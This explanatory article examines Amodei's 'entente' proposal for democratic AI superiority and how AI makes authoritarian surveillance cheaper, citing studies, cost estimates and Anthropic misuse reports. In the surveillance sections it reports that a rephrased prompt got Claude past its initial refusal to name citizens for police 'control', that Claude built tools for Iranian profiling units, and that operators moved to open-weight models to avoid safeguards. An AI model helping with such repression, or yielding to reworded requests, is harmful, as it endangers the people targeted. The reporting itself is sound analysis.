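# Authoritarian use of AI for surveillance and cyber warfare, and the "entente" strategy of democratic AI superiority

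## The entente proposal and the argument behind it

The entente strategy is a proposal for a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), use it for military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition. It responds to the worry that AI could let an authoritarian government watch its whole population, break into other countries' computers, and gain a military advantage with far fewer people than these tasks need today. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set out the strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

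Most of that essay describes what AI might do for the world within five to ten years if all goes well, such as curing diseases, treating mental illness and speeding up growth in poor countries. The entente appears in the fourth of five parts, on peace and governance, where Amodei is less optimistic. He expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to think it will favour democracy or peace in the same way. AI can help either side in a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance would, if anything, help autocrats. He also recalls earlier hopes that failed, including American policymakers' belief that trade would make China more liberal.

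### What the proposal contains

Amodei calls the strategy his "current guess" at the best way to keep democracies ahead. It has six parts, in this order:

1. Secure the supply chain for AI.
2. Scale quickly, which means building larger and more capable AI systems as fast as possible.
3. Block or delay adversaries' access to key resources such as chips and the equipment for making them.
4. Use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". This is the stick.
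5. Offer the benefits of AI to a wider and wider group of countries, in exchange for their support for the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. This is the carrot.
6. Isolate the remaining adversaries until they are better off accepting the same bargain: they stop competing with the democracies, receive the benefits, and avoid a fight with a stronger opponent.

The coalition would gain its lead in AI by securing supply chains, scaling quickly and restricting access to chips. It would then use that lead to achieve military superiority and to share the benefits of AI. Amodei compares the offer of shared benefits to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme under which the United States offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries.

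The proposal is short and leaves much open. Amodei says the advantage should be clear, "even just a temporary one", but does not quantify it. He does not name the coalition's members, say who would admit new ones, or explain how anyone would tell that a rival had really given up competing. He does say that the plan will be very difficult, that it needs close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, and that balancing carrot and stick will take extraordinary wisdom.

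If the strategy worked, it could lead to what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, and many people in the West shared the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's hope that liberal democracy had won for good. Amodei thinks that if democracies controlled the most powerful AI, individual countries might also become more democratic. Richer, healthier and better educated people tend to want a say in how they are governed. Democracies could also provide information channels and AI services that autocracies lack the technical means to block. He imagines every dissident carrying an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Milošević government in Serbia.

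This last hope is hard to reconcile with the bargain, which is meant to give rival governments a reason to stop competing. Uncensored AI would give their citizens the means to remove them, so a ruling party weighing the offer would have to consider that accepting it would mean losing its censorship and perhaps its rule.

### Powerful AI, compute and frontier models

An AI model is a program that developers train on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models.

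Amodei's argument concerns what he calls powerful AI, which would go beyond the frontier models of 2024. Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing people and ordering materials, and could work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment. The resources used to train it could then run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

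A million copies running at ten times human speed would do the desk work of ten million people, as long as nothing outside the computer slowed them down. In 2024 Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. In January 2026 he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* and wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away.

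Chips take up much of the proposal because developers need compute to make a model capable, and the amount of compute then limits how many copies of it can run. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document the "scaling laws", the observation that AI systems get predictably better at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training. A country that stole a rival's best model but had a tenth of the rival's chips could run, very roughly, a tenth as many copies.

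Amodei lists five obstacles that intelligence on this scale would still face: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He applies the list mainly to medicine and economic growth, but it applies equally to weapons, which people have to build and test.

### The argument as four claims

Amodei does not lay out his case as a series of premises, but it is easier to examine in that form:

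1. AI removes old limits on repression.
2. AI gives a state power over other states.
3. Whoever leads in AI can keep the lead or widen it.
4. So democracies must lead.

On repression, the essay says little more than that AI seems likely to make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. The fuller argument is that AI could replace the people repression depends on. A government that wants to read everybody's messages has had to pay, supervise and trust human readers, and police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. Software that did the same work would remove much of the cost and most of the chance of refusal. The argument is weaker if a shortage of willing staff never limited repression, for instance if a government already represses about as much as it wants to.

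Amodei fears that autocracies with powerful AI could conquer or sabotage democracies, which is why his argument treats AI in one country as a problem for the rest. He describes no specific weapon or method, so the claim rests on a general inference that a very large supply of expert labour would lead to economic and military strength. The strength of that inference depends on how much the obstacles he lists would slow down an army.

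The strategy's urgency depends on the claim that a lead in AI lasts. If leads closed by themselves within a few months, a democracy that fell behind could catch up, and an autocracy that pulled ahead would have little time to exploit its advantage. Amodei writes only that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". The usual explanation for a lasting lead is feedback, in which a capable AI helps to build a more capable one, so the leader moves further ahead. In a footnote, Amodei accepts that this will probably happen but expects its effect to be smaller than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will determine the pace of progress.

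That view is awkward for the entente proposal. If feedback is weak, followers stay close, and the coalition has to turn a short lead into a lasting advantage, such as alliances or a military position, before they catch up. If feedback is strong, even a small lead could become decisive, which makes the strategy more attractive to democracies and more alarming to everyone else.

The conclusion that democracies must lead also depends on premises that the other three claims do not supply. One is that somebody will build powerful AI soon whatever the democracies do, since otherwise an agreement not to build it would serve them better. Another is that the leader will be able to control what it builds. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, rejects this premise in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his reply to Amodei, and calls the entente a "suicide race". A third is that democracies would not misuse the same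 powers. The magazine Current Affairs attacked Amodei on this ground, calling his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic and objecting to giving more power to the American military under its current president.

The belief that leading in AI is important is common well outside Anthropic. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, quotes the claim in the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy that AI "will decide the future of military power". It also quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Such statements are weak evidence that the claim is true, but better evidence that governments may act on it. A government that expects its rivals to do so has a reason to hurry even if it doubts the claim. The paper itself argues for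 restraint in American foreign policy.

### Where the idea came from

Amodei wrote in a footnote that "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, and that the paper laid out roughly the strategy he was describing. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title, though it may have published the work under another name. Tegmark, writing in the same month, also attributed the word "entente" to RAND, but he may have taken the attribution from Amodei's footnote. He added that other people privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

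The most similar published proposal came two months later from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to "secure democratic advantage in the domain of frontier AI". It proposed a small inner coalition for defence against hostile uses of AI, a larger circle of producers and suppliers around it, and looser arrangements for the wider international community. The paper's four authors included Jason Matheny, whom the Hoover Institution identifies as RAND's president and chief executive.

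There is no evidence that Amodei had this paper in mind, and the two proposals differ in important ways. Zelikow and colleagues wanted governments to find out what the worst actors could do with the most advanced models and to prepare defences. They set military uses of AI aside as a separate subject and took no position on when AI would reach the upper limits of human ability. Their plan does not include Amodei's "stick", which is military superiority achieved through AI.

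The idea of a democratic alliance on AI is older than both texts. In 2020 *Agile Alliances*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that the United States should work with its allies to shape AI around liberal democratic values and resist its authoritarian uses. Matheny was CSET's founding director, so the same people carried some of this thinking from one institution to the next. Amodei's version is more ambitious because his coalition would control a technology he expects to outperform the best human experts, and would use it to end the competition altogether.

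RAND has no single position on the matter. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) described eight possible futures, which they tested and revised through 26 interviews. They define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. One future is called "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads". In another, "The New '90s", whose title resembles Amodei's eternal 1991, a centralised AGI effort strengthens the United States. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China gains from centralised development, and in "AGI Coup", both the United States and its adversaries lose power. Pavel, Ke and colleagues chose these futures for the size of their effects, not their likelihood, so by including a democratic coalition they were neither predicting nor recommending one. In *The AGI Rideout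 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advised the United States not to try to win the race or restrict its pace, but to concentrate on avoiding disaster along the way.

Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compared six model strategies for the United States, again for RAND. The newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As published a summary, written by ChatGPT, that lists them:

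- preserve responsible American leadership in AI technology;
- speed up the use of AI across the American economy;
- make the United States the hub of the world's AI networks;
- ensure that AI at home is safe and does what its makers intend;
- spread the benefits among the American people;
- share the benefits with the world.

The entente draws on three of the six strategies but is not listed as one itself. Its fast scaling and chip restrictions come from technological leadership, its power to isolate rivals from the network hub, and its incentives from benefits for the world. At least in this summary, none of the six has military superiority as its stated goal. The entente proposal also includes little about the use of AI across a country's ordinary businesses and offices. According to the summary, countries have historically gained more advantage from spreading a technology widely than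 from inventing it. Mazarr and Agachi expect AI to separate strong countries from weak ones through its use in thousands of tasks in business, government, education and the military, though perhaps more slowly than some enthusiasts claim. If they are right, a coalition could have the best models and still lose ground to a rival that used slightly worse ones more widely.

### Which states, and whose interest

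Amodei writes of a "resurgent authoritarian bloc" without listing its members. In American security debates the phrase usually covers China and Russia and, to a lesser extent, Iran and North Korea, but China dominates the discussion of AI because it is the only one of them that builds models close to the frontier. Zelikow and colleagues warned in December 2024 that the best open-weight model might already be Chinese. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with enough compute can run and alter it. Anthropic has since published two scenarios for 2028 that depend largely on whether the United States keeps its advantage in compute over China. Amodei and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the entente strategy, because the company sells access to frontier models and a government that followed the strategy would want American developers to grow quickly,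 work closely with them, and hold back their Chinese competitors. Tegmark raised the possibility that a wish to avoid regulation lay behind the call for "scaling quickly", and he compared it with the arguments of the tobacco and oil industries, though he did not pursue the point. The commercial interest does not make the argument wrong, and Amodei has not always taken the position it would suggest. In 2026 he supported pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

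## How AI makes mass surveillance and repression cheaper

A government that wants to watch its people and punish dissent has to do five things:

1. Collect data from cameras, phones, social media and informers.
2. Identify the people who appear in the data.
3. Join the separate records about each person.
4. Infer who is disloyal, or what someone intends to do.
5. Act on the result, for instance by deleting a post, visiting someone at home or detaining them.

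The AI of the 2010s helped mostly with identifying people, by recognising faces, voices and number plates. It made little sense of what people wrote or said. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, can read, translate and write ordinary text, and write software. They can therefore take over desk work in all five steps.

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's investigators, who look for misuse of Claude. Their September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers surveillance operations they found among the company's users between January and July. Outsiders cannot check most of the details, and Anthropic gains from alarm about China, but the company has little reason to invent cases in which its own product helps a secret police force.

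### Collecting data and identifying people

China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, according to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), published on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Language models can write the software that gathers and sorts surveillance data. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It can write a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not stop the platform, which runs on local machines with other models.

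Face recognition turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for faces in a database. If two lists are close enough, the system reports a match. The operator decides how close the lists must be. With a looser setting, the system finds more wanted people but also mistakes more other people for them.

Russian cities had more than a million cameras by July 2024, about 230,000 of them in Moscow, according to *Surveillance of the population*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) describes how the cameras are used against men who challenge their draft orders in court. The enlistment office marks these men in government databases as if they were draft dodgers, and police can then detain them when a camera recognises them. Oleg Filatchev,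 who heads the rights group Civil Alliance of Russia, said that police detained a 19-year-old client of his in the metro in October 2025. They took him to a conscription centre that was reportedly holding about 20 other men in a similar position.

That account rests on one rights group, but it fits an older pattern. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* draws on interviews with 29 people whom police had stopped in Moscow metro stations. All but one had understood from officers that facial recognition had flagged them. OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political repression, knows of at least 595 cases in which the authorities used the technology against dissenters. In 141 cases, police detained people preventively, often on days when they expected a protest.

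Language models can identify people from their writing. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) mentions studies in which models matched pseudonymous forum accounts to LinkedIn profiles, or inferred users' locations, incomes and ages. Someone who posts under a pseudonym may still mention a school, a commute and a job over several years. With enough patience, a human investigator could always combine such clues for one person, but a model can try it for everyone on the forum.

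### Joining records and inferring loyalty

The best-known system for joining records, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, is older than today's language models. It is used by the police in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the authorities began detaining Uyghurs and other Muslims on a mass scale around 2017. In *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, a CIVICUS interview from March 2026, Fergus Ryan of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) describes how the platform combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants and gives individuals a risk score. Police can then detain someone for a pattern of behaviour, without suspecting any particular crime.

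A platform like this works best with data already organized into fields, such as an ID number, a place and a time. Much of what people reveal about their politics is in chats, posts and conversations, which a person previously had to read first. Language models can turn that material into fields. One operator aligned with the Chinese government used Claude to convert messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into structured records in Chinese. The operator was tracking Uyghurs in Syria and wanted profiles of people who might be easier to recruit because of financial stress or separation from their families. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude also drafted messages to them in Syrian dialect and translated the replies.

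In Iran, two security units used Claude to build tools for a shared case-management system called Arman. A file in Arman held a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab for "action". One of the units claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, a small number in a country of about 90 million people.

The Xinjiang scores are guesses about loyalty based on conduct. A language model can also use the meaning of what people write. An account that Anthropic linked to S2T, a surveillance company that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's demographic group, location and political leaning, with a confidence rating for each answer. Anthropic does not report how often the answers were right, and the model's own confidence ratings cannot replace a measured error rate.

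In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines a government using powerful AI to produce a complete list of everyone who disagrees with it, even if they never say so. The operations that Anthropic found were much less ambitious. Nearly all of them targeted groups that the same governments had pursued for years, such as Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kong democrats and Iranian exiles. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing its targets.

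### Acting on the result

Governments have automated censorship further than any other response. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), ASPI's December study of China, describes systems that scan text, images and video and delete banned material within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own platforms, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell such systems to smaller firms that would struggle to build them.

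Language models also bring censorship into the answers people get. Ryan and colleagues showed six models 200 images likely to trigger censorship, including pictures of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and asked about them in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. ChatGPT, Gemini and two Chinese models, Ernie and DeepSeek, answered nearly every time. Alibaba's Qwen answered fewer than 30 per cent of the prompts with sensitive images when the researchers used Alibaba's own cloud service. When they used an American host, it answered 98 per cent in English, 80 per cent in Simplified Chinese and 65 per cent in Traditional Chinese.

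The gap between the two hosts suggests that most of the refusals came from a filter around the model. The refusals that remained in Chinese probably came from the model's training. Qwen on Alibaba's service also rejected some pictures of protests unrelated to China, such as Black Lives Matter marches, as if protest itself were sensitive.

A model that does answer can still mislead. The Chinese models tended to leave out words such as "crackdown" when describing the Tiananmen pictures. Ryan told CIVICUS that an Alibaba model had described a protest against abuses in Xinjiang as people holding signs with "incorrect statements". An error message at least shows users that something is missing, which they may not realize when they read a smooth, false description.

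In Iran, police officers and vetted members of the public use an app called Nazer to report women who seem to be breaking the hijab rules in cars, taxis and even ambulances. They enter the number plate, place and time. The system then automatically sends the vehicle's owner a message threatening to impound it if the offence happens again, according to Iran International's account of a United Nations inquiry. Nazer relies on people to spot the target, a job that cameras do in the Moscow metro, where police officers then make the arrest.

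Language models can also recommend what the police should do to each person. A police academy student in China tried to use Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after the student changed the prompt, it named ten private citizens for "control". Officers would still have had to carry out that control, which could mean stopping people from filing a petition, summoning them for a coercive talk or watching their movements closely.

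### What it costs to read everyone's messages

Suppose that 1.4 billion people, roughly the population of China, each send 30 messages a day, and that each message is 20 tokens long. A token is the unit in which language models process text, about three quarters of an English word. The daily total is

1.4 billion × 30 × 20 = 840 billion tokens.

At $0.05 per million tokens, which is at the low end for small models, reading everything once would cost about $42,000 a day, or $15 million a year.

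The same text comes to about 630 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours can read 120,000 words, so a government would need 5.25 million readers. Paying them $20 a day each would cost $105 million a day, or 2,500 times as much as the model.

*AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) cites a law-review article by Gregory Brazeal on how the high cost of human labour has limited state surveillance. The limit was never absolute, since the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, eventually had roughly one employee for every 180 people, though it was an extreme case. By comparison, five million human readers in a population of 1.35 billion would be about one for every 270 people.

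The $42,000 is a low estimate. A model that sees each message alone will miss jokes and references to earlier conversations. If the government uses a better model at $1 per million tokens and has it read ten times as much text for context, the bill rises to $8.4 million a day, or about $3 billion a year. A large state could afford that, and it is still only a twelfth of what human readers would cost without the extra context. Neither estimate includes the cost of getting the messages. A 2017 law requires Chinese companies to cooperate with state intelligence, but the operator of an end-to-end encrypted service such as Signal cannot read its users' messages and so cannot hand them over.

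These figures weaken the case for the entente strategy, because sorting text messages doesn't require a frontier model. Every surveillance case Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not its newer and more capable ones. Export controls might keep China from building the best models but still leave it with more than enough compute to read its citizens' messages. The case for the strategy is stronger for the abuses Amodei fears from powerful AI, such as breaking into any computer or working out opinions people have never expressed.

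Reading the messages is also only the first step. If the model flagged one message in 10,000, it would produce 4.2 million flags a day. An officer who spent a minute on each could check 480 in an eight-hour day, so the government would need 8,750 officers to check them all. It would save the most money by acting on the flags without checking them, but then no one would catch the model's mistakes before they affected people.

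### Why errors might not stop an autocrat

Take a city of 10 million people, 1,000 of whom organise protests. A system catches 99 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

- organisers flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- other people flagged: 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990

The police now have a list of about 101,000 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to an organiser. Organisers are so rare that even with a small error rate, the system wrongly flags far more people than it correctly identifies.

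A conscientious court would reject a flag like this as proof, because the flag alone makes it only about 1 per cent likely that the person did what the state alleges. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, and criminal courts require much stronger proof. Judges may also object to the surveillance even when it finds the right person. Russian police, for example, used social media and cameras to trace a man who had protested alone in the Moscow metro. In July 2023, as EUAA notes, the European Court of Human Rights found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. Russia had already left the European Convention by then, and its police kept using the system.

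An autocrat might be fairly satisfied with the same list. He could lose power if he misses an organiser, while a false alarm mostly harms the person wrongly flagged. He could also bar the 101,000 people from travelling, or send officers to warn them, instead of imprisoning them. A thousand pairs of officers, each making five visits a day, would get through the list in about three weeks. Most of the people they visited would be innocent, but some of those would then be more careful about whom they met and what they posted. How much this kind of pressure reduces unrest is an empirical question.

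He could also require a second system to agree before anyone is listed. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the list would contain about 980 organisers and 1,000 other people, so about half of it would be right. Real systems would probably do worse because they make some of the same mistakes. For example, both might wrongly flag a student who reads foreign news and has activist friends.

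Mistakes do harm an autocrat. People obey partly because they expect obedience to keep them safe, so punishing obedient people gives them less reason to obey. False alarms also waste officers' time. In St Petersburg in 2026, police detained a man whom face recognition had identified as the Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest*, his documents showed that he was the singer of a Russian rock band. Officers can correct a mistaken identification by checking documents, but that won't tell them whether someone has been wrongly flagged as planning a protest.

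### Which enforcers AI replaces

Amodei claims that the need for human enforcers limits autocracies. That limit depends partly on how many people a government can afford to employ and partly on what those people will agree to do.

AI already saves labour in surveillance. According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit dealing with religious affairs shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. One operator ran four streams of work at once and used Claude to turn sources in several languages into dossiers in Chinese. The targets included Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan exiles and members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. Each dossier had to list the target's activities connected with China, any scandals, and "grab handles", meaning weaknesses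 that officials could exploit.

Anthropic believes the accounts belonged to an operation aligned with the Chinese government. The targets matched the priorities of the party offices that deal with religion, and one user said they were a state information security officer. Anthropic does not report how much the old teams produced, so it is hard to say how much output the unit gained on top of its savings in wages.

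AI has wholly or partly taken over tasks including reading, translating, analysing, writing reports and programming. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 advertisements for online censors in China and found that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. Users keep inventing code words, and thousands of reviewers look for them and feed them into the software. Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce companies' dependence on human reviewers.

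AI has done little to replace the people who use force. Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 75 people, describes the fiercest repression in the country for decades. It reports that after mass protests in January 2026, security forces dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed to arrest him, and intelligence officers repeatedly visited the family of a young woman in Istanbul who had supported the protesters on Instagram. Software may have helped to find some of the targets, but people made the arrests, delivered the threats and filmed the confessions. Iran does not appear to have run short of people willing to do this work, which counts against the idea that human reluctance always holds a dictatorship back.

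Reluctance matters most when a government orders its forces to attack a crowd. In Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces did not attack a march of about 70,000 people, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but the government found other commanders and the army opened fire. A language model could not have replaced the soldiers in either city. Armed drones might one day be able to. Amodei imagines swarms large enough to follow every citizen, but he presents them as something that powerful AI would make possible.

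AI could make soldiers and police less likely to refuse orders, even if it replaces none of them. A government that reads its officers' messages can remove those whose loyalty is in doubt before it needs them. If it finds protest organisers early enough, the crowd may never gather, and no soldier will have to decide whether to shoot. With fewer analysts, there are also fewer people who might leak what they have seen. These effects seem to support Amodei's claim better than the idea that software will replace the police.

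Models can also refuse, but so far they do so unreliably. In the Syrian operation, Claude refused to help with covert interrogation. In Iran, it refused when the units openly asked it to profile people, but it built many of the tools they used for profiling. Klein told Axios that some operators had switched to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can train it not to refuse.

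### What is in use and what is planned

The Xinjiang platform, the Moscow cameras, Nazer and Lakana 360 have all gone into service. Other systems are at an earlier stage, and their buyers and sellers have reasons to make them sound finished. S2T's platform was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account in June 2026, and Anthropic found no sign that the later stages in the company's sales brochure, such as breaking into people's devices, had been used on real targets. About 50,000 cameras in St Petersburg reportedly have software for recognising ethnicity, but it may not work well.

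Hong Kong's "AI City Brain" is only a plan. The city's leader, John Lee, announced it on September 16, 2026 as a way to combine data from government departments and improve emergency response. A senior official later said its purpose was not to watch individuals. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) notes that the proposal includes a police-led platform for major incidents, and warns that the combined data could be used for surveillance if access has no clear limits.

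China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, has created a demand for surveillance that AI cannot yet fully meet. The law makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching, forbids parents from passing on ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and claims to bind people outside China. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) highlights Article 31, which includes a duty to delete and report content, and Article 52, which requires local governments to strengthen early warning of risks in ethnic affairs. The paper argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour for enforcement on this scale, an inference from the law's breadth and the systems China already has.

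Language is an obstacle to AI surveillance because most models learn mainly from English and Mandarin, and companies have little commercial reason to train them well in Uyghur or Tibetan. The Chinese state is therefore paying to develop its own models. In 2025 Ryan and colleagues found that it was developing, and in some cases testing, tools to monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and that it hoped to use them on speakers of those languages abroad as well. A year later Lopez tested several models and found that they would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked, although Chinese rules have long banned such content. Lopez thinks the state has made progress in collecting the language data it needs, but that the commercial models people use have not yet benefited. Security agencies may have better models that outsiders cannot test.

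## Measured effects, exports and limits of AI-assisted repression

Cheaper surveillance does not by itself keep a government in power. The best-known attempt to measure whether it helps is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether face recognition reduced unrest in China in the 2010s and whether police orders made the firms that sold it more innovative.

### Whether face recognition reduced unrest

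Beraja and colleagues matched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, drawn from a database kept by China's Ministry of Finance, with a list of 7,837 face-recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts with the police and other security agencies. One, from Heilongjiang province in 2018, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used 9,267 local events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. Only about a quarter of these were protests. The rest were demands, such as requests for material aid, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

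When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Places that expect unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison might make AI seem to cause the unrest. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which the police can't control. They started with 18 weather measurements and had an algorithm choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Thunder, visibility, rain and air pressure appeared in the strongest combinations. Weather alone predicted little and mattered mostly on days with unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because good weather doesn't bring people out if they have nothing to protest about.

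They then compared how much the same weather raised unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought different amounts of AI. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = b × weather + c × AI + d × (weather × AI) + other factors,

where "weather" means how favourable conditions are to unrest, "AI" means the stock of earlier police purchases, and both are in standard deviations from the average. They found that b was 0.918 and d was −0.227. With an average stock of AI, a one-unit improvement in the weather raised unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. With a stock one standard deviation above average, it raised unrest by 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691, which is about a quarter less.

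The reduction was half or more where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks. The second result is evidence against the idea that modern, well-run prefectures simply had less unrest.

The estimate of a quarter is uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost no reduction to about a half. Although the weather was random, the purchases were not, and a prefecture that spent heavily on face recognition may also have recruited more informers or paid off more petitioners. Beraja and colleagues tested several rival explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion, and none accounted for the result, but they had no data on informers or payoffs. They measured a change in the number of mostly small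 local events, not the survival of the regime, and they do not conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the best evidence for Amodei's claim that AI reduces an autocrat's need for enforcers, though hiring fewer patrol officers is very different from having an army of machines.

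None of these findings can be carried over to language models. Face recognition identifies people who have already appeared in front of a camera, while a language model can be used to read their plans before they protest. It might therefore prevent more protests, but it might also prevent fewer, because messages are much more ambiguous than faces and protesters can use language models too.

Several accounts from 2026 describe newer systems without measuring their effects. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) reports on a study by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, that used more than 300,000 procurement records to describe surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Such records could support a new version of the weather test, but alone they show only what the authorities bought. China Media Project's *Chinese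 Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) covers patents and proposals for systems that would alert police as soon as an incident begins to develop. Ji Jing's *AI-empowered safety* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025 and names AI as a main cause. A single national total cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes that year, including in how the police recorded crimes.

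### How police orders helped the firms

In the second half of *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues examine firms that won their first government contract from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest. Two years later, such a firm had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers such as shops. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting.

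The likely reason is that a police contract provides data as well as money. A firm that trains its software on video from thousands of street cameras can use what it learns in other products. Contracts with non-security government offices in the same troubled prefectures generally led to smaller increases.

Economists have often expected autocracies to innovate poorly, partly because inventors fear that the state will take what they build. These results suggest that repression can spur some innovation, which can then strengthen repression. A democratic coalition therefore can't count on autocracy to hold its rivals back. But most of the new products were small improvements, as the researchers acknowledge, and it is unclear how far the result extends to language models, which learn mainly from text, so street video would do little to help train them.

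### Who buys surveillance AI and who sells it

The same four economists used company announcements and news reports to find 1,636 AI export deals between 2008 and 2021 (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*). China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. In "smart city" systems, which connect cameras and other equipment across a city, China had 158 deals and Germany had 124.

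The averages below are for the 100 largest economies, divided by how democratic they are.

| Average deals per buying country, 2008–2021 | From China | From the United States | From all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong democracies (48) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies (52) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Strong democracies buy more surveillance AI overall, largely because they are richer. Beraja and colleagues therefore controlled for income and distance, and compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics. They found that weak democracies and autocracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. They found no such pattern in American exports of surveillance AI, or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies.

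Weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years with more unrest, and their purchases had not been rising beforehand. Strong democracies showed no such pattern. An earlier version of *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* found that countries with little AI investment of their own were especially likely to buy from China.

The purchases also coincided with worse elections, measured by factors such as harassment of the opposition and biased media. The evidence that the purchases caused this decline is weaker, because a government that fears losing power may buy cameras and arrest its opponents in the same year, and the arrests alone could make the elections worse.

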